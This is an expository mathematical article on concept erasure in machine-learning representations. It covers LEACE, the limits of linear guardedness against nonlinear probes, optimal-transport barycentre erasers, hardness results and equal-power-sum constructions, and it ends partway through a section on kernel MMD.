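# Why erasure of a concept cannot be guaranteed against every nonlinear adversary

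## What concept erasure promises, and the linear case that has an exact solution

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing one piece of information from the numbers a machine-learning model works with. A language model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called a representation, and does its further work on that vector rather than on the words. The representation of a short biography will usually encode the person's profession and also their gender, even if nobody needs the gender. An eraser alters the vector, ideally removing the gender while leaving the profession as easy to read as before.

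Let X be the original representation, A the concept to erase (such as binary gender), and Y the label for a useful task, such as predicting profession. The erasure function r turns X into the erased representation R = r(X). An adversary is any predictor that tries to recover A from R. Most adversaries appear only in theorems, and a probe is one that someone has trained to test what the erasure left behind. A probe's accuracy should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For example, if 70% of the people in a dataset are men, always guessing "man" is 70% accurate. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus the chance level.

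Much of the research uses one collection of biographies. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues gathered 397,340 biographies from the public web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict occupation from the text. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A classifier using only word occurrences recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would have increased the profession's gender imbalance. The researchers also tried deleting first names, pronouns and titles before training. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women, a new classifier could still predict gender from the stripped text 65.5% of the time using word occurrences and 68.2% using a neural network. Deletion fails because too many ordinary words correlate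 weakly with gender, which is a good reason to edit the text's vector representation instead.

One use of erasure is fairness, and a closely related use is privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which hospitals may want to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without disclosing which patients had a chest tube. The other main use is to find out what a model relies on. An experimenter erases a concept from the model's inner layers, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies this idea to image models. Incomplete erasure is a more serious problem for this second use. If the concept survives in a form that the eraser missed but the network can use, unchanged behaviour is no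 evidence that the network doesn't rely on the concept. Neural networks can extract a great deal of information that a simple probe cannot.

### Guarding a concept against a class of predictors

An eraser can defeat one kind of predictor and fail against another, so a definition of success has to specify the predictors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) specifies them as a family V, such as all logistic regressions. The V-information from R to A is the lowest expected loss (the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) that a member of V can reach by ignoring R and making the same guess every time, minus the lowest expected loss that a member can reach by using R. R guards A against V when this difference is zero or, in practice, smaller than a chosen ε.

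Let V contain only linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum b + w·R of the coordinates. Linear guardedness then means that no linear predictor of A from R beats a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, require this to hold for every convex loss. A convex loss has a curve that never bends downward. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, but not plain accuracy.

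Now let V contain every function there is. V-information becomes ordinary mutual information, and it vanishes only under full independence, when R has the same distribution for every value of A. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about A an observer loses, on average, by seeing R:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R), where H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the values a of the concept, and H(A | R) is the same quantity computed from the probabilities of A given R, then averaged over R. If A is a fair coin flip, H(A) is 1 bit, so I(R; A) ranges from 0, when R and A are independent, to 1, when R determines A.

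Total variation distance has a more direct link to what an adversary can do. It compares the distributions P₀ and P₁ of R in the two groups and reports the largest disagreement about any event E, that is, any region in which R might fall:

TV(P₀, P₁) = max over E of |P₁(E) − P₀(E)|

When the groups are equally common, an adversary who guesses A = 1 inside E and A = 0 outside is right with probability ½P₁(E) + ½(1 − P₀(E)), which equals ½ + ½(P₁(E) − P₀(E)). The largest possible value of P₁(E) − P₀(E) is the total variation distance, TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.1, the maximum accuracy is 55%, regardless of the adversary's computing power.

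Mapping every input to zero trivially achieves full independence from A. An eraser must also leave the rest of X mostly unchanged, which makes the problem difficult.

### The theorem for linear adversaries

For linear adversaries, a formula gives both. In an earlier paper, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues set the problem up as a game in which one player picks the best linear predictor of A and the other picks a projection to make that prediction worse. They solved the game exactly for linear regression. For logistic regression, the natural choice when the concept is a category, they found no closed form and used iterative optimisation instead.

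A year later Belrose and colleagues proved that the whole condition comes down to averages. R linearly guards A exactly when the mean of R is the same in every group, or equivalently when every coordinate of R has zero covariance with A. For a binary concept with p = P(A = 1) the equivalence of those two statements is one line:

Cov(R, A) = p(1 − p) (E[R | A = 1] − E[R | A = 0])

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear score b + w·R and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. Applied inside each group, it gives

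E[L(b + w·R, A)] ≥ E[L(b + w·E[R | A], A)] = E[L(b + w·E[R], A)]

The first step replaces each member of a group with the group's mean, which cannot increase the loss. The second step uses the assumption that the group means are equal. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same score, b + w·E[R]. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

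The proof of the other direction needs only logistic regression. Suppose no linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than the best constant predictor. Then it is optimal to set the weights w to 0 and predict probability p for everyone. At an optimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. Here that gradient is E[(p − A)R] = −Cov(R, A), so the covariance must be zero.

As He and colleagues point out, the theorem implies that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the same data used to fit the eraser will output a constant. An auditor who runs this test therefore learns nothing about how the eraser performs on fresh data, where the means may differ slightly, or against other kinds of probe.

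### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Many edits equalise the means, so Belrose and colleagues look for the one that moves the vectors least. They consider affine functions r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix and d is the length of the vector, and solve

minimise E‖PX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(PX + b, A) = 0

Let μ be the mean of X, S its covariance matrix, and c = Cov(X, A) the list of covariances between each coordinate and a binary concept. The solution, which they named LEACE for least-squares concept erasure, is

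r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Π W (x − μ), with W = S^(−1/2)

The formula reads from right to left. Subtract the mean. Multiply by W, which whitens the data, meaning that afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Apply Π, the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc, to pick out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with A. Undo the whitening with W⁻¹, and subtract the result from x. (If S has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place; if the concept has k values, Π covers up to k − 1 directions.) For a binary concept the formula simplifies to

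r(x) = x − c · [cᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀS⁻¹c]

The first bracket is proportional to the score that linear regression would assign for A. LEACE computes the best linear prediction of A and moves the vector back along c in proportion to that prediction.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example that shows why the whitening helps. Let X₁ and A be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let X₂ = X₁ + A. Only the second coordinate covaries with A, so a crude remedy is to set it to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. The formula's score for A is X₂ − X₁, which here is A itself, so it subtracts A from the second coordinate and leaves the vector (X₁, X₁). The mean squared change is then only 1, because the formula uses the first coordinate to preserve the part of the second that is unrelated to A. The same solution is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product, not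 only the Euclidean one.

The problem is easy because covariance is linear, so Cov(PX + b, A) = Pc. The constraint is therefore Pc = 0, which is a set of linear equations on the entries of P. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, has vectors of 768 numbers in its base version, which gives 768 equations in 589,824 unknowns. The matrices that satisfy them form a linear subspace, and the objective is a convex quadratic, so finding the best matrix is a standard least-squares problem. The data distribution affects the problem only through μ, S and c. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later dropped the restriction to affine functions in its *free form leace* post but kept linear adversaries as the target.

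Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than the majority guess, as the theorem implies. The existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between the sexes in how often it recognised people's true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained that classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises averages over the whole population, but a linear predictor may still detect gender among people who share a profession, as He and colleagues stress.

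Keeping the edit small makes it easier to measure what a model relies on. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from losing the part-of-speech information. An older method that also equalises the means, but with a larger edit, raised the loss to 3.24, which would have badly overestimated the model's dependence on parts of speech. LEACE remains in use, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that one common way of steering a generative model away from a concept is identical to LEACE if the data have mean zero and are already white.

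### Equal means, different spreads

This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear adversaries, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X be normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups and standard deviation 1 when A = 0 and 3 when A = 1. The means are equal, so c = 0 and LEACE leaves X unchanged, giving R = X. The guarantee against linear adversaries still holds.

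Yet large values of X, positive or negative, come mostly from the second group. The two bell curves cross at |x| = 1.57, and guessing A = 1 when |X| exceeds 1.57 is right for 88% of the first group and 60% of the second, or about 74% overall. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.48, so no adversary can do better. X carries about 0.27 bits of information about A, out of a possible 1. This information is easy to exploit because X² averages 1 in one group and 9 in the other, a difference that a linear predictor can use if it receives X² instead of X.

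Even a linear rule can be somewhat more accurate than chance here. Guessing A = 1 only when X exceeds 1.57 is right 62% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case, a predictor that always gives the correct answer a probability barely above one half, so that its accuracy is perfect but its loss is almost that of a coin toss.

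Real representations show the same weakness. *MANCE* (2026), which describes a nonlinear eraser, observes that LEACE leaves the two groups with different variances along some directions, and that nonlinear probes use these differences. The eraser first projects out the two directions in which the variances differ most.

Stacking linear pieces can also undo linear erasure. For example, if points form evenly placed clusters in the four quadrants of a plane, and A alternates from each quadrant to the next, a linear predictor of A gains nothing from the points' positions. But a four-way classifier can identify the quadrant using only straight boundaries, and its output reveals A. Ravfogel and colleagues built such classifiers on biographies from which they had linearly erased gender, and four to eight output classes were enough to recover nearly all of the gender information.

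### What full independence would require

To guard against arbitrary adversaries, an edit must make X fully independent of A. Two whole distributions must then match, rather than just two averages as in the linear case, and nobody has a general formula for the smallest edit that achieves this. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that the task is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because X might contain A in encrypted form and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

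One can try to erase against a chosen set of adversaries instead. But matching the means left differences in the variances, and matching those too would leave other features of the distribution that some adversary could use, because no finite list of such features is complete. Kernel methods compare very many nonlinear features at once, but they have a version of this problem too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, judge that all methods before theirs remained vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries.

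Engineers have only a sample of the distribution, so a probe may fail because it had too little data or was poorly designed, even if the concept is still recoverable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that its eraser guards against every predictor if R is exactly independent of A in the population and R and A together allow a perfect reconstruction of X. The paper also notes that training on finite data may not satisfy these conditions.

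Making the representation independent of A can also remove useful information. In the coin example, an eraser could keep only the sign of X. The sign is positive half the time in both groups, so no adversary can learn anything about A from it, and the erasure is perfect. But the eraser also discards the magnitude of X, which does no harm if Y depends only on the sign but may do serious harm if Y depends on the magnitude.

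## Optimisation results: why requiring full independence removes the formula

LEACE restricts both sides: the adversary must be linear, and the eraser must be affine. The restriction on the eraser turns out to be unnecessary. EleutherAI kept the same target, Cov(r(X), A) = 0, but let r be any function of x, and a closed-form solution survived. For a binary concept with p = P(A = 1) and c = Cov(X, A), the smallest edit in mean square is

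r(x) = x − c · (f(x) − p) / Var f(X), where f(x) = E[A | X = x]

Here f(x) is the probability that A = 1 given the representation x, so f is the best possible predictor of the concept from X. LEACE has the same form, with the best linear predictor in place of f.

To prove this, we first replace A by its average at each x, f(x). Since r(X) depends only on X, this leaves the covariance unchanged, so Cov(r(X), A) = Cov(r(X), f(X)). Every coordinate of R must therefore be uncorrelated with a single random variable, f(X). If we treat random variables as vectors with inner product E[UV], then after subtracting the means, "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular". The perpendicular vector nearest to X is the residual from regressing X on f(X). This residual is a function of x, so it is a valid eraser, and no other eraser is closer to X.

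The mean squared change is ‖c‖² / Var f(X), so the edit can be smaller when the predictor is better. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and X is a single number that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each, with mean −1 in one group and +1 in the other. LEACE has to map everything to 0, which gives a mean squared change of 2. The free-form eraser is r(x) = x − 1.82 tanh(x), which reduces the change to 1.82. It makes the group means equal, but the edited value R exceeds 0.41 for 12% of one group and for less than 0.1% of the other, a difference that a nonlinear adversary can easily exploit.

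This approach requires knowing f, an arbitrary function of all the coordinates, whereas LEACE needs only means and covariances. EleutherAI describe estimating f as a non-trivial problem, especially in high dimensions, and suggest training a neural network on a large dataset. If part of X contains A in encrypted form, computing f requires breaking the cipher.

For linear guardedness, though, a bad estimate of f does limited damage. Take any score s(x) that correlates with A and use

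r(x) = x − c · (s(x) − E[s(X)]) / Cov(s(X), A)

The covariance of R with A is then c − c = 0, however poor the score, although a worse score makes the edit larger. When full independence is required, a poor score can leave R dependent on A.

### Erasers that use the label

In interpretability experiments the researcher often knows A for every input, so the eraser can take it as a second input. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* solves this version. Let δ be the difference between the group means of X. The smallest edit is

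r(x, a) = x − (a − p) δ

This is the free-form formula with the true label in place of its prediction. It shifts each group so that the means coincide. In the example with means −1 and +1, it moves everyone by 1, and both groups end up with the same normal distribution. The result is fully independent of the label, but only because the groups already had the same shape.

With other shapes, the result can be worse than no erasure. Let X be 0 or 1, with X = 1 for 60% of the group A = 1 and 40% of the group A = 0. If the groups are equally common, the best adversary guesses A correctly from X 60% of the time. The means differ by 0.2, so the formula subtracts 0.1 from X in the group A = 1 and adds 0.1 in the group A = 0. The first group now has the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the second has 0.1 and 1.1. Both means are 0.5, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess in convex loss. But the four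 values are all different, so an adversary who looks them up identifies A every time.

EleutherAI warn about this effect. In their preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data erased in this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. They think the method is safer on a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the artefacts. An eraser that uses only X, such as LEACE, cannot add information about A, because the data processing inequality guarantees that I(r(X); A) ≤ I(X; A).

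### From a few linear equations to infinitely many nonlinear ones

Linear guardedness requires Cov(w·R, A) = 0 for every weight vector w. Full independence requires the same for every bounded function g:

Cov(g(R), A) = 0 for all bounded g

To see why, let g equal 1 when R falls inside an event E and 0 otherwise. The covariance is then p(1 − p)[P₁(E) − P₀(E)], where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of R in the two groups. This is zero for every E only if P₀ and P₁ are identical. For a concept with more than two values, the condition must hold for the indicator of each value.

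Both conditions consist of infinitely many equations. In the linear case, d of them imply the rest, because w·R is a linear combination of R's d coordinates. If R can take infinitely many values, the bounded functions of R have no such finite basis.

The infinitely many equations for full independence are not linear in r. If they were, they might still be manageable. LEACE's equations are linear, so if two erasers each make the covariance zero, their average does too. But the average of two erasers that achieve full independence may not achieve it. Suppose X is −2 or 2 with equal chance when A = 1, and −1 or 1 with equal chance when A = 0. One eraser outputs the sign of x. Another outputs the sign of x for the outer points (±2) and the opposite sign for the inner points (±1). Both achieve full independence, because each outputs −1 or 1 with equal chance in both groups. Their average, however,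 maps the inner points to 0 and the outer points to −1 or 1, which reveals A completely. The set of valid erasers is therefore not convex, and a search that improves an eraser step by step can get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

The problem is also nested, with an adversary's optimisation inside the eraser's:

minimise E‖r(X) − X‖² over r, subject to (max over |g| ≤ 1 of Cov(g(R), A)) = 0

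In theory, the inner problem is easy to solve, since the best g is +1 wherever P(A = 1 | R) exceeds p and −1 elsewhere. But g depends on the distribution of R, so it changes with every edit. In the earlier example of two groups with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3, the best adversary guesses A = 1 when |X| exceeds 1.57. Dividing every x by 100 makes that rule useless, but an adversary who lowers the threshold to 0.0157 is right exactly as often as before. With linear adversaries, there is no inner problem to solve, because equal group means defeat all of them at once.

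In practice, engineers train an adversary, adjust the eraser against it, and repeat. Simai and colleagues observe that erasure by adversarial training is often incomplete and that the optimisation can be unstable. The eraser in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* also removes the concept gradually.

Allowing random erasers does restore convexity. Let K(r | x) be the probability of output r for input x, and let Q₀ and Q₁ be the distributions of X in the two groups. If X and R take finitely many values, full independence means that

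Σₓ K(r | x) [Q₁(x) − Q₀(x)] = 0 for every output r

Both this and the expected squared change are linear in K, so the problem is a linear programme. Standard software can solve it if it is small enough, but its size grows with the number of possible inputs. Dividing each of the 768 coordinates of a BERT vector into just two cells gives 2⁷⁶⁸ possible inputs.

### The smallest edit when the eraser knows A

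If the eraser can use the label, it is possible to say exactly what the best edit looks like, even for full independence. R must have a single distribution, ν, in every group, so within group a the eraser has to turn Q_a into ν. The least mean squared movement that can do this is the squared Wasserstein distance:

W₂²(Q_a, ν) = min E‖U − V‖², where U has distribution Q_a and V has distribution ν

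The minimum is over all ways of pairing U with V. This is the central quantity of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. Averaging over groups, where p_a is the share of group a, gives

E‖R − X‖² ≥ Σₐ p_a W₂²(Q_a, ν) ≥ min over ν′ of Σₐ p_a W₂²(Q_a, ν′)

The distribution that attains the last minimum is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups, the analogue of an average for distributions. If every group has a density and finite variance, a deterministic map takes each one to the barycentre with the smallest possible mean squared displacement, so both inequalities become equalities. Xu and Strohmer (2022) proved this in any finite dimension in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*. Their theorem concerns the best prediction of Y that is independent of A, and erasure is the special case where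 Y is X.

With two groups, let T be the map from Q₀ to Q₁ that moves points the smallest mean squared distance. Each point x in group 0 has a partner T(x) in group 1, and the eraser replaces both with their weighted average, (1 − p)x + pT(x). The mean squared distance the eraser moves points, taken over both groups, is p(1 − p) W₂²(Q₀, Q₁).

For the groups with standard deviations 1 and 3, T(x) = 3x. The halfway point between x and 3x is 2x, so the eraser maps x to 2x when A = 0 and to 2x/3 when A = 1. Both groups then have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and no adversary can tell them apart. Points in group 0 move by x and points in group 1 move by x/3. Since x² averages 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1, the mean square change is 1 in each group and therefore 1 overall. Mapping everything to 0 would give a mean square change of 5.

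The output of an exact barycentre map is independent of A by construction, so the map cannot backfire as Oracle LEACE can. An approximate map still uses the label, and its errors may encode that label.

### Where the barycentre has a formula

In one dimension, the cheapest map preserves rank. It sends the median of one group to the median of the other, the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile, and so on. If F_a is the cumulative distribution function of group a and F_a⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a rank into a value, then the best eraser is

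r(x, a) = Σ_b p_b F_b⁻¹(F_a(x))

In the example, the 90th percentile is x = 1.28 in the narrow group and x = 3.84 in the wide one, and both values become 2.56.

This formula comes from research on fair regression, which requires a prediction, such as a salary, to be independent of A. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) interprets it as giving the same salary to two candidates who have the same rank within their own groups. The paper's algorithm estimates ranks by sorting unlabelled data, after adding a little noise to break ties. For any data distribution and any initial predictor, the largest remaining gap between two groups' cumulative distribution functions is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) derives the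 same optimal predictor and proves that independence raises the mean squared prediction error by exactly the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the barycentre.

Ranks do not extend to vectors, because two vectors have no natural order. But there is an explicit map for normal distributions in any dimension. If the groups have means m₀ and m₁ and invertible covariance matrices S₀ and S₁, it is

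T(x) = m₁ + M(x − m₀), with M = S₀^(−1/2) (S₀^(1/2) S₁ S₀^(1/2))^(1/2) S₀^(−1/2)

The matrix M stretches and compresses the first group until its covariance equals the second's. The cost also has a formula, which Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, uses to check a lower bound on prediction error:

W₂² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr(S₀ + S₁ − 2(S₀^(1/2) S₁ S₀^(1/2))^(1/2))

The first term comes from aligning the means, and the trace comes from aligning the spreads. In the running example they are 0 and 1 + 9 − 6 = 4, and multiplying their sum by p(1 − p) = ¼ gives the change of 1 found above.

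Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the same map while studying how to steer a language model, for instance from toxic towards non-toxic text, by moving the representations of one group onto those of the other. They showed that if only the means have to match, the smallest affine edit adds the difference in means to every vector in the source group. If the covariances have to match too, the smallest edit is T. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that T reduces to the simple shift when the covariances are equal, which may help to explain why steering by a shift often works. For erasure, however, moving one group the whole way changes the representations more than necessary. In the running example the edit has size 2, twice that of moving both groups to the middle.

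For more than two normal groups, the barycentre is again normal, but its covariance S̄ appears on both sides of an equation:

S̄ = Σₐ p_a (S̄^(1/2) S_a S̄^(1/2))^(1/2)

Xu and Strohmer call the solution nearly closed-form because it is unique and a simple iteration converges to it. The same equations hold for any family of distributions that are shifted and stretched copies of one shape.

Real representations need not belong to such a family. Applying the formulas for normal distributions to them still matches the groups' means and covariances, and Xu and Strohmer proved that this is the smallest label-aware edit that does so. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) uses the same theory to derive an optimal eraser called QLEACE, which removes the differences in means and covariances that a quadratic predictor could use. QLEACE made images harder to recognise, while LEACE hardly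 affected them.

Matching means and covariances is a stronger requirement than linear guardedness, but still much weaker than full independence. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal chance in one group and standard normal in the other. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula leaves X unchanged. An adversary can still identify the group every time by checking whether R is exactly −1 or 1.

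### How hard is it to compute a barycentre?

Without a formula, the minimum barycentre cost has to be computed by an algorithm. Suppose each of k groups is a list of n points in d dimensions. *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2021) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find this cost in time polynomial in n, k, d and the number of digits in the data. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so they would take this as strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Under a slightly stronger standard assumption, randomised algorithms cannot even approximate the cost to within an additive error ε in time polynomial in those quantities and 1/ε, with distances scaled to the size of the data.

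The proof uses the fact that computing a barycentre is closely related to a simpler task, which is to choose one point from each of k groups so that the chosen points lie as close together as possible. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà show that this task can encode the well-known hard problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another. They represent each vertex by a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every edge that touches it. Two different vertices then have inner product 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. Every group contains a copy of all the vertices, with an adjustment to prevent the same vertex from being chosen twice. If the graph contains k mutually connected vertices, the closest k points correspond to such a set.

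The problem is hard only when the number of groups k and the dimension d are both large. When d is fixed, an algorithm solves it in time roughly proportional to (nk)^d, and when k is fixed, a linear programme with n^k variables suffices. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a binary concept, where k = 2 and the problem reduces to matching two lists of points, a standard task solvable in polynomial time. But for the 28 occupations in the biographies, a thousand people per occupation would require 10⁸⁴ variables. An approximation that needs less computation places the barycentre only on points already in the data, and its objective value is at most twice the minimum.

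Solving the problem for a list of representations also gives only new positions for the points on that list, not a function that can be applied to a new representation.

### What is lost when the label is unavailable

All of these barycentre maps need the label of each input when they are applied. Xu and Strohmer regard this as a serious practical weakness because sensitive information has to accompany every record through the pipeline, where it may leak. In many applications the label is also unavailable. For example, a company screening biographies may have gender labels for its training set but not for new applicants.

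Without the label A, the eraser must treat two people with the same representation identically, whatever their groups, and this can require much larger changes. In the earlier example, X is 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. An eraser with access to A can move a third of the ones in the first group and a third of the zeros in the second to 0.5. Both groups then have 40% zeros, 40% ones and 20% halves, at a mean squared change of 0.05. Without A, the linear equations above imply K(r | 0) = K(r | 1) for every output r, so R is independent of X and keeps no information about it. The best remaining eraser always outputs 0.5, with a mean squared change of 0.25, five times as much.

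Richer representations allow more label-free erasers. For the normal groups with standard deviations 1 and 3, an eraser that keeps only the sign of X needs no label. If it outputs 1.6 for positive x and −1.6 for negative x, the mean squared change is about 2.45. The smallest mean squared change without the label is therefore between 1, the optimum with the label, and 2.45.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied the closest problem with a known theory. They seek the most accurate prediction of a number Y from X alone that is independent of a binary A. Some inputs are relatively more common in one group and some in the other. The predictions are independent of A exactly when they turn these two excesses into the same distribution. Under mild conditions the best predictor is unique, and it solves another barycentre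 problem, in which changing the prediction at x from η(x) to y costs

(η(x) − y)² / |Δ(x)|

Here η(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the unconstrained prediction, and Δ(x) measures how strongly x indicates one group over the other. Changing predictions for inputs that are almost equally common in both groups is inefficient, because it affects many people and corrects only a small imbalance.

Unlike the formula based on ranks, this characterisation does not give an explicit predictor. The solution depends on Δ(x), which is in effect an estimate of the missing label. It may also reverse the order of two people in the same group, so some well-qualified members of a protected group may lose out to less qualified members of that group. If X never determines A with certainty and η does not already satisfy independence, no label-free predictor can both satisfy independence and preserve the order within groups.

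Even this theory covers only a single output number, while an erased representation has hundreds or thousands. Solving the linear programme on a sample doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If every vector in the sample is different, each one belongs to a single group, so a function of x can look up the label. The programme then reproduces the label-aware solution for the sample and provides no rule for vectors outside it.

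### Proved hard, or only unsolved?

"No closed form" thus covers several situations. The NP-hardness theorem applies to barycentres of many groups in many dimensions, when each group is a finite list and the eraser knows the label. It does not show that erasing gender is hard. For two groups in high dimensions with known labels, the optimum has a precise description, and an efficient algorithm exists for finite lists, but the map T has no general formula outside special families such as the normal distributions.

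The label-free problem, which most users of LEACE would want to solve, is less well understood. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is intractable in general, a conjecture supported by the encryption argument. Divol and Gaucher state that their solution has no explicit formula, but this describes the form of their result and does not prove that a formula is impossible. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the subject largely an open problem. The difficulty also depends on how one measures the size of an edit. Counting lost bits instead of squared distance leads to minimum entropy coupling, which is NP-hard even for two distributions.

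## Results on classes of adversaries: why no list of tests is complete

Because full independence is so hard to achieve, an engineer may prefer to erase A only against a class V of predictors that an attacker is likely to use. The theorem for linear adversaries shows exactly what this achieves. Suppose each member of V gives R a score g(R), and V also contains every shifted or rescaled version of g. A score is a single number, so it is a one-dimensional representation in its own right. By the theorem, a predictor gains nothing from it under any convex loss exactly when its average is the same in every group. R therefore guards A against V if and only if

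E[g(R) | A = a] is the same for every a, for each g in V

If two scores each have equal averages across the groups, so does any weighted sum of them, but their squares and their product may not. Guarding against V therefore covers only the members of V, their weighted sums, and any function that such sums can approximate arbitrarily closely.

### Groups that pass every test on a list

However long a finite list of functions is, two groups can agree on all of them and still have no value of R in common. Take m functions g₁, …, g_m and any m + 2 possible values of R. Look for a number d(r) for each value r such that

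Σ d(r) = 0 and Σ d(r) g_j(r) = 0 for every j

These are m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution that is not all zeros. Let one group take the values where d is positive, with probabilities proportional to d, and the other the values where d is negative, with probabilities proportional to −d. The two groups then have the same average for every function on the list, but a lookup table of the values recovers A every time.

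There are examples from number theory in which all the probabilities are equal. Let R be uniform on {0, 3, 5, 6} when A = 0 and uniform on {1, 2, 4, 7} when A = 1. Both sets sum to 14, and their squares both sum to 70, so R has mean 3.5 and mean square 17.5 in each group. A logistic regression on R and R², trained to its optimum, outputs a constant. An eraser that only matches means and variances, such as QLEACE, has nothing to correct and leaves R unchanged. Yet R determines A completely, and a lookup table with eight entries recovers A from R.

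As with linear guardedness, accuracy can still exceed chance. For example, a quadratic that is positive only at 1 and 2 classifies six of the eight values correctly. If cubes are added to the list, a predictor can also achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess, because the cubes sum to 368 in one group and 416 in the other. A cubic that changes sign at 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5 classifies seven of the eight values correctly.

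An eraser could also match the cubes, but similar sets exist for any degree. *Double L-values of Negative Weight Admitting Series Representations* (Iju and Nakamura, 2026) uses the general construction, which Prouhet found in 1851. It writes the numbers from 0 to 2^l − 1 in binary and separates those with an even number of ones from those with an odd number. The two sets then have equal sums of k-th powers for every k up to l − 1. With l = 3 this gives the sets above, since 0, 3, 5 and 6 are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The numbers from 0 to 2,047 are enough to defeat every polynomial of degree 10.

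The proof is short. *The Thue-Morse Transform* (2026) uses a polynomial in which xⁿ has a plus sign if n has an even number of ones and a minus sign otherwise. This polynomial factorises:

Σ ± xⁿ = (1 − x)(1 − x²)(1 − x⁴) ⋯ (1 − x^(2^(l−1)))

Choosing the power of x from a bracket puts a one in the corresponding binary place of n and flips the sign. Each of the l brackets is zero at x = 1, so the polynomial and its first l − 1 derivatives are zero there. The j-th derivative at x = 1 is the signed sum of n(n − 1)⋯(n − j + 1). Every power of n up to l − 1 is a linear combination of these products, so the signed sums of those powers are also zero.

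Similar examples exist for concepts with more than two values. *The Prouhet-Tarry-Escott Problem and Generalized Thue-Morse Sequences* (2013) studies how to divide integers into any number of sets with equal sums of powers. For instance, {0, 5, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {2, 4, 6} all have mean 4.

If R is bounded and every power of R has the same mean in each group, then the groups have the same distribution, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function. But a complete list of these tests is infinite, and for vectors the number of tests grows quickly with the degree. The 768 coordinates of a BERT representation have 295,296 products of two coordinates and about 75.8 million products of three.

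### What a characteristic kernel adds

Kernel methods can handle infinitely many functions at once. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two points, and it equals the inner product of two feature vectors φ(x) and φ(y), which may be infinitely long. A common choice for numbers is the Gaussian kernel

κ(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2s²)

where the width s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The functions that are linear in the features form a large space, with a norm ‖g‖ that is small for smooth functions and large for rapidly varying ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest difference in averages that any function of norm at most 1 can produce:

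MMD = max over ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of |E[g(R) | A = 1] − E[g(R) | A = 0]|

The maximum needs no search. Let R₁ and R₁′ be independent draws from one group, and R₀ and R₀′ independent draws from the other. Then

MMD² = E κ(R₁, R₁′) + E κ(R₀, R₀′) − 2 E κ(R₁, R₀)

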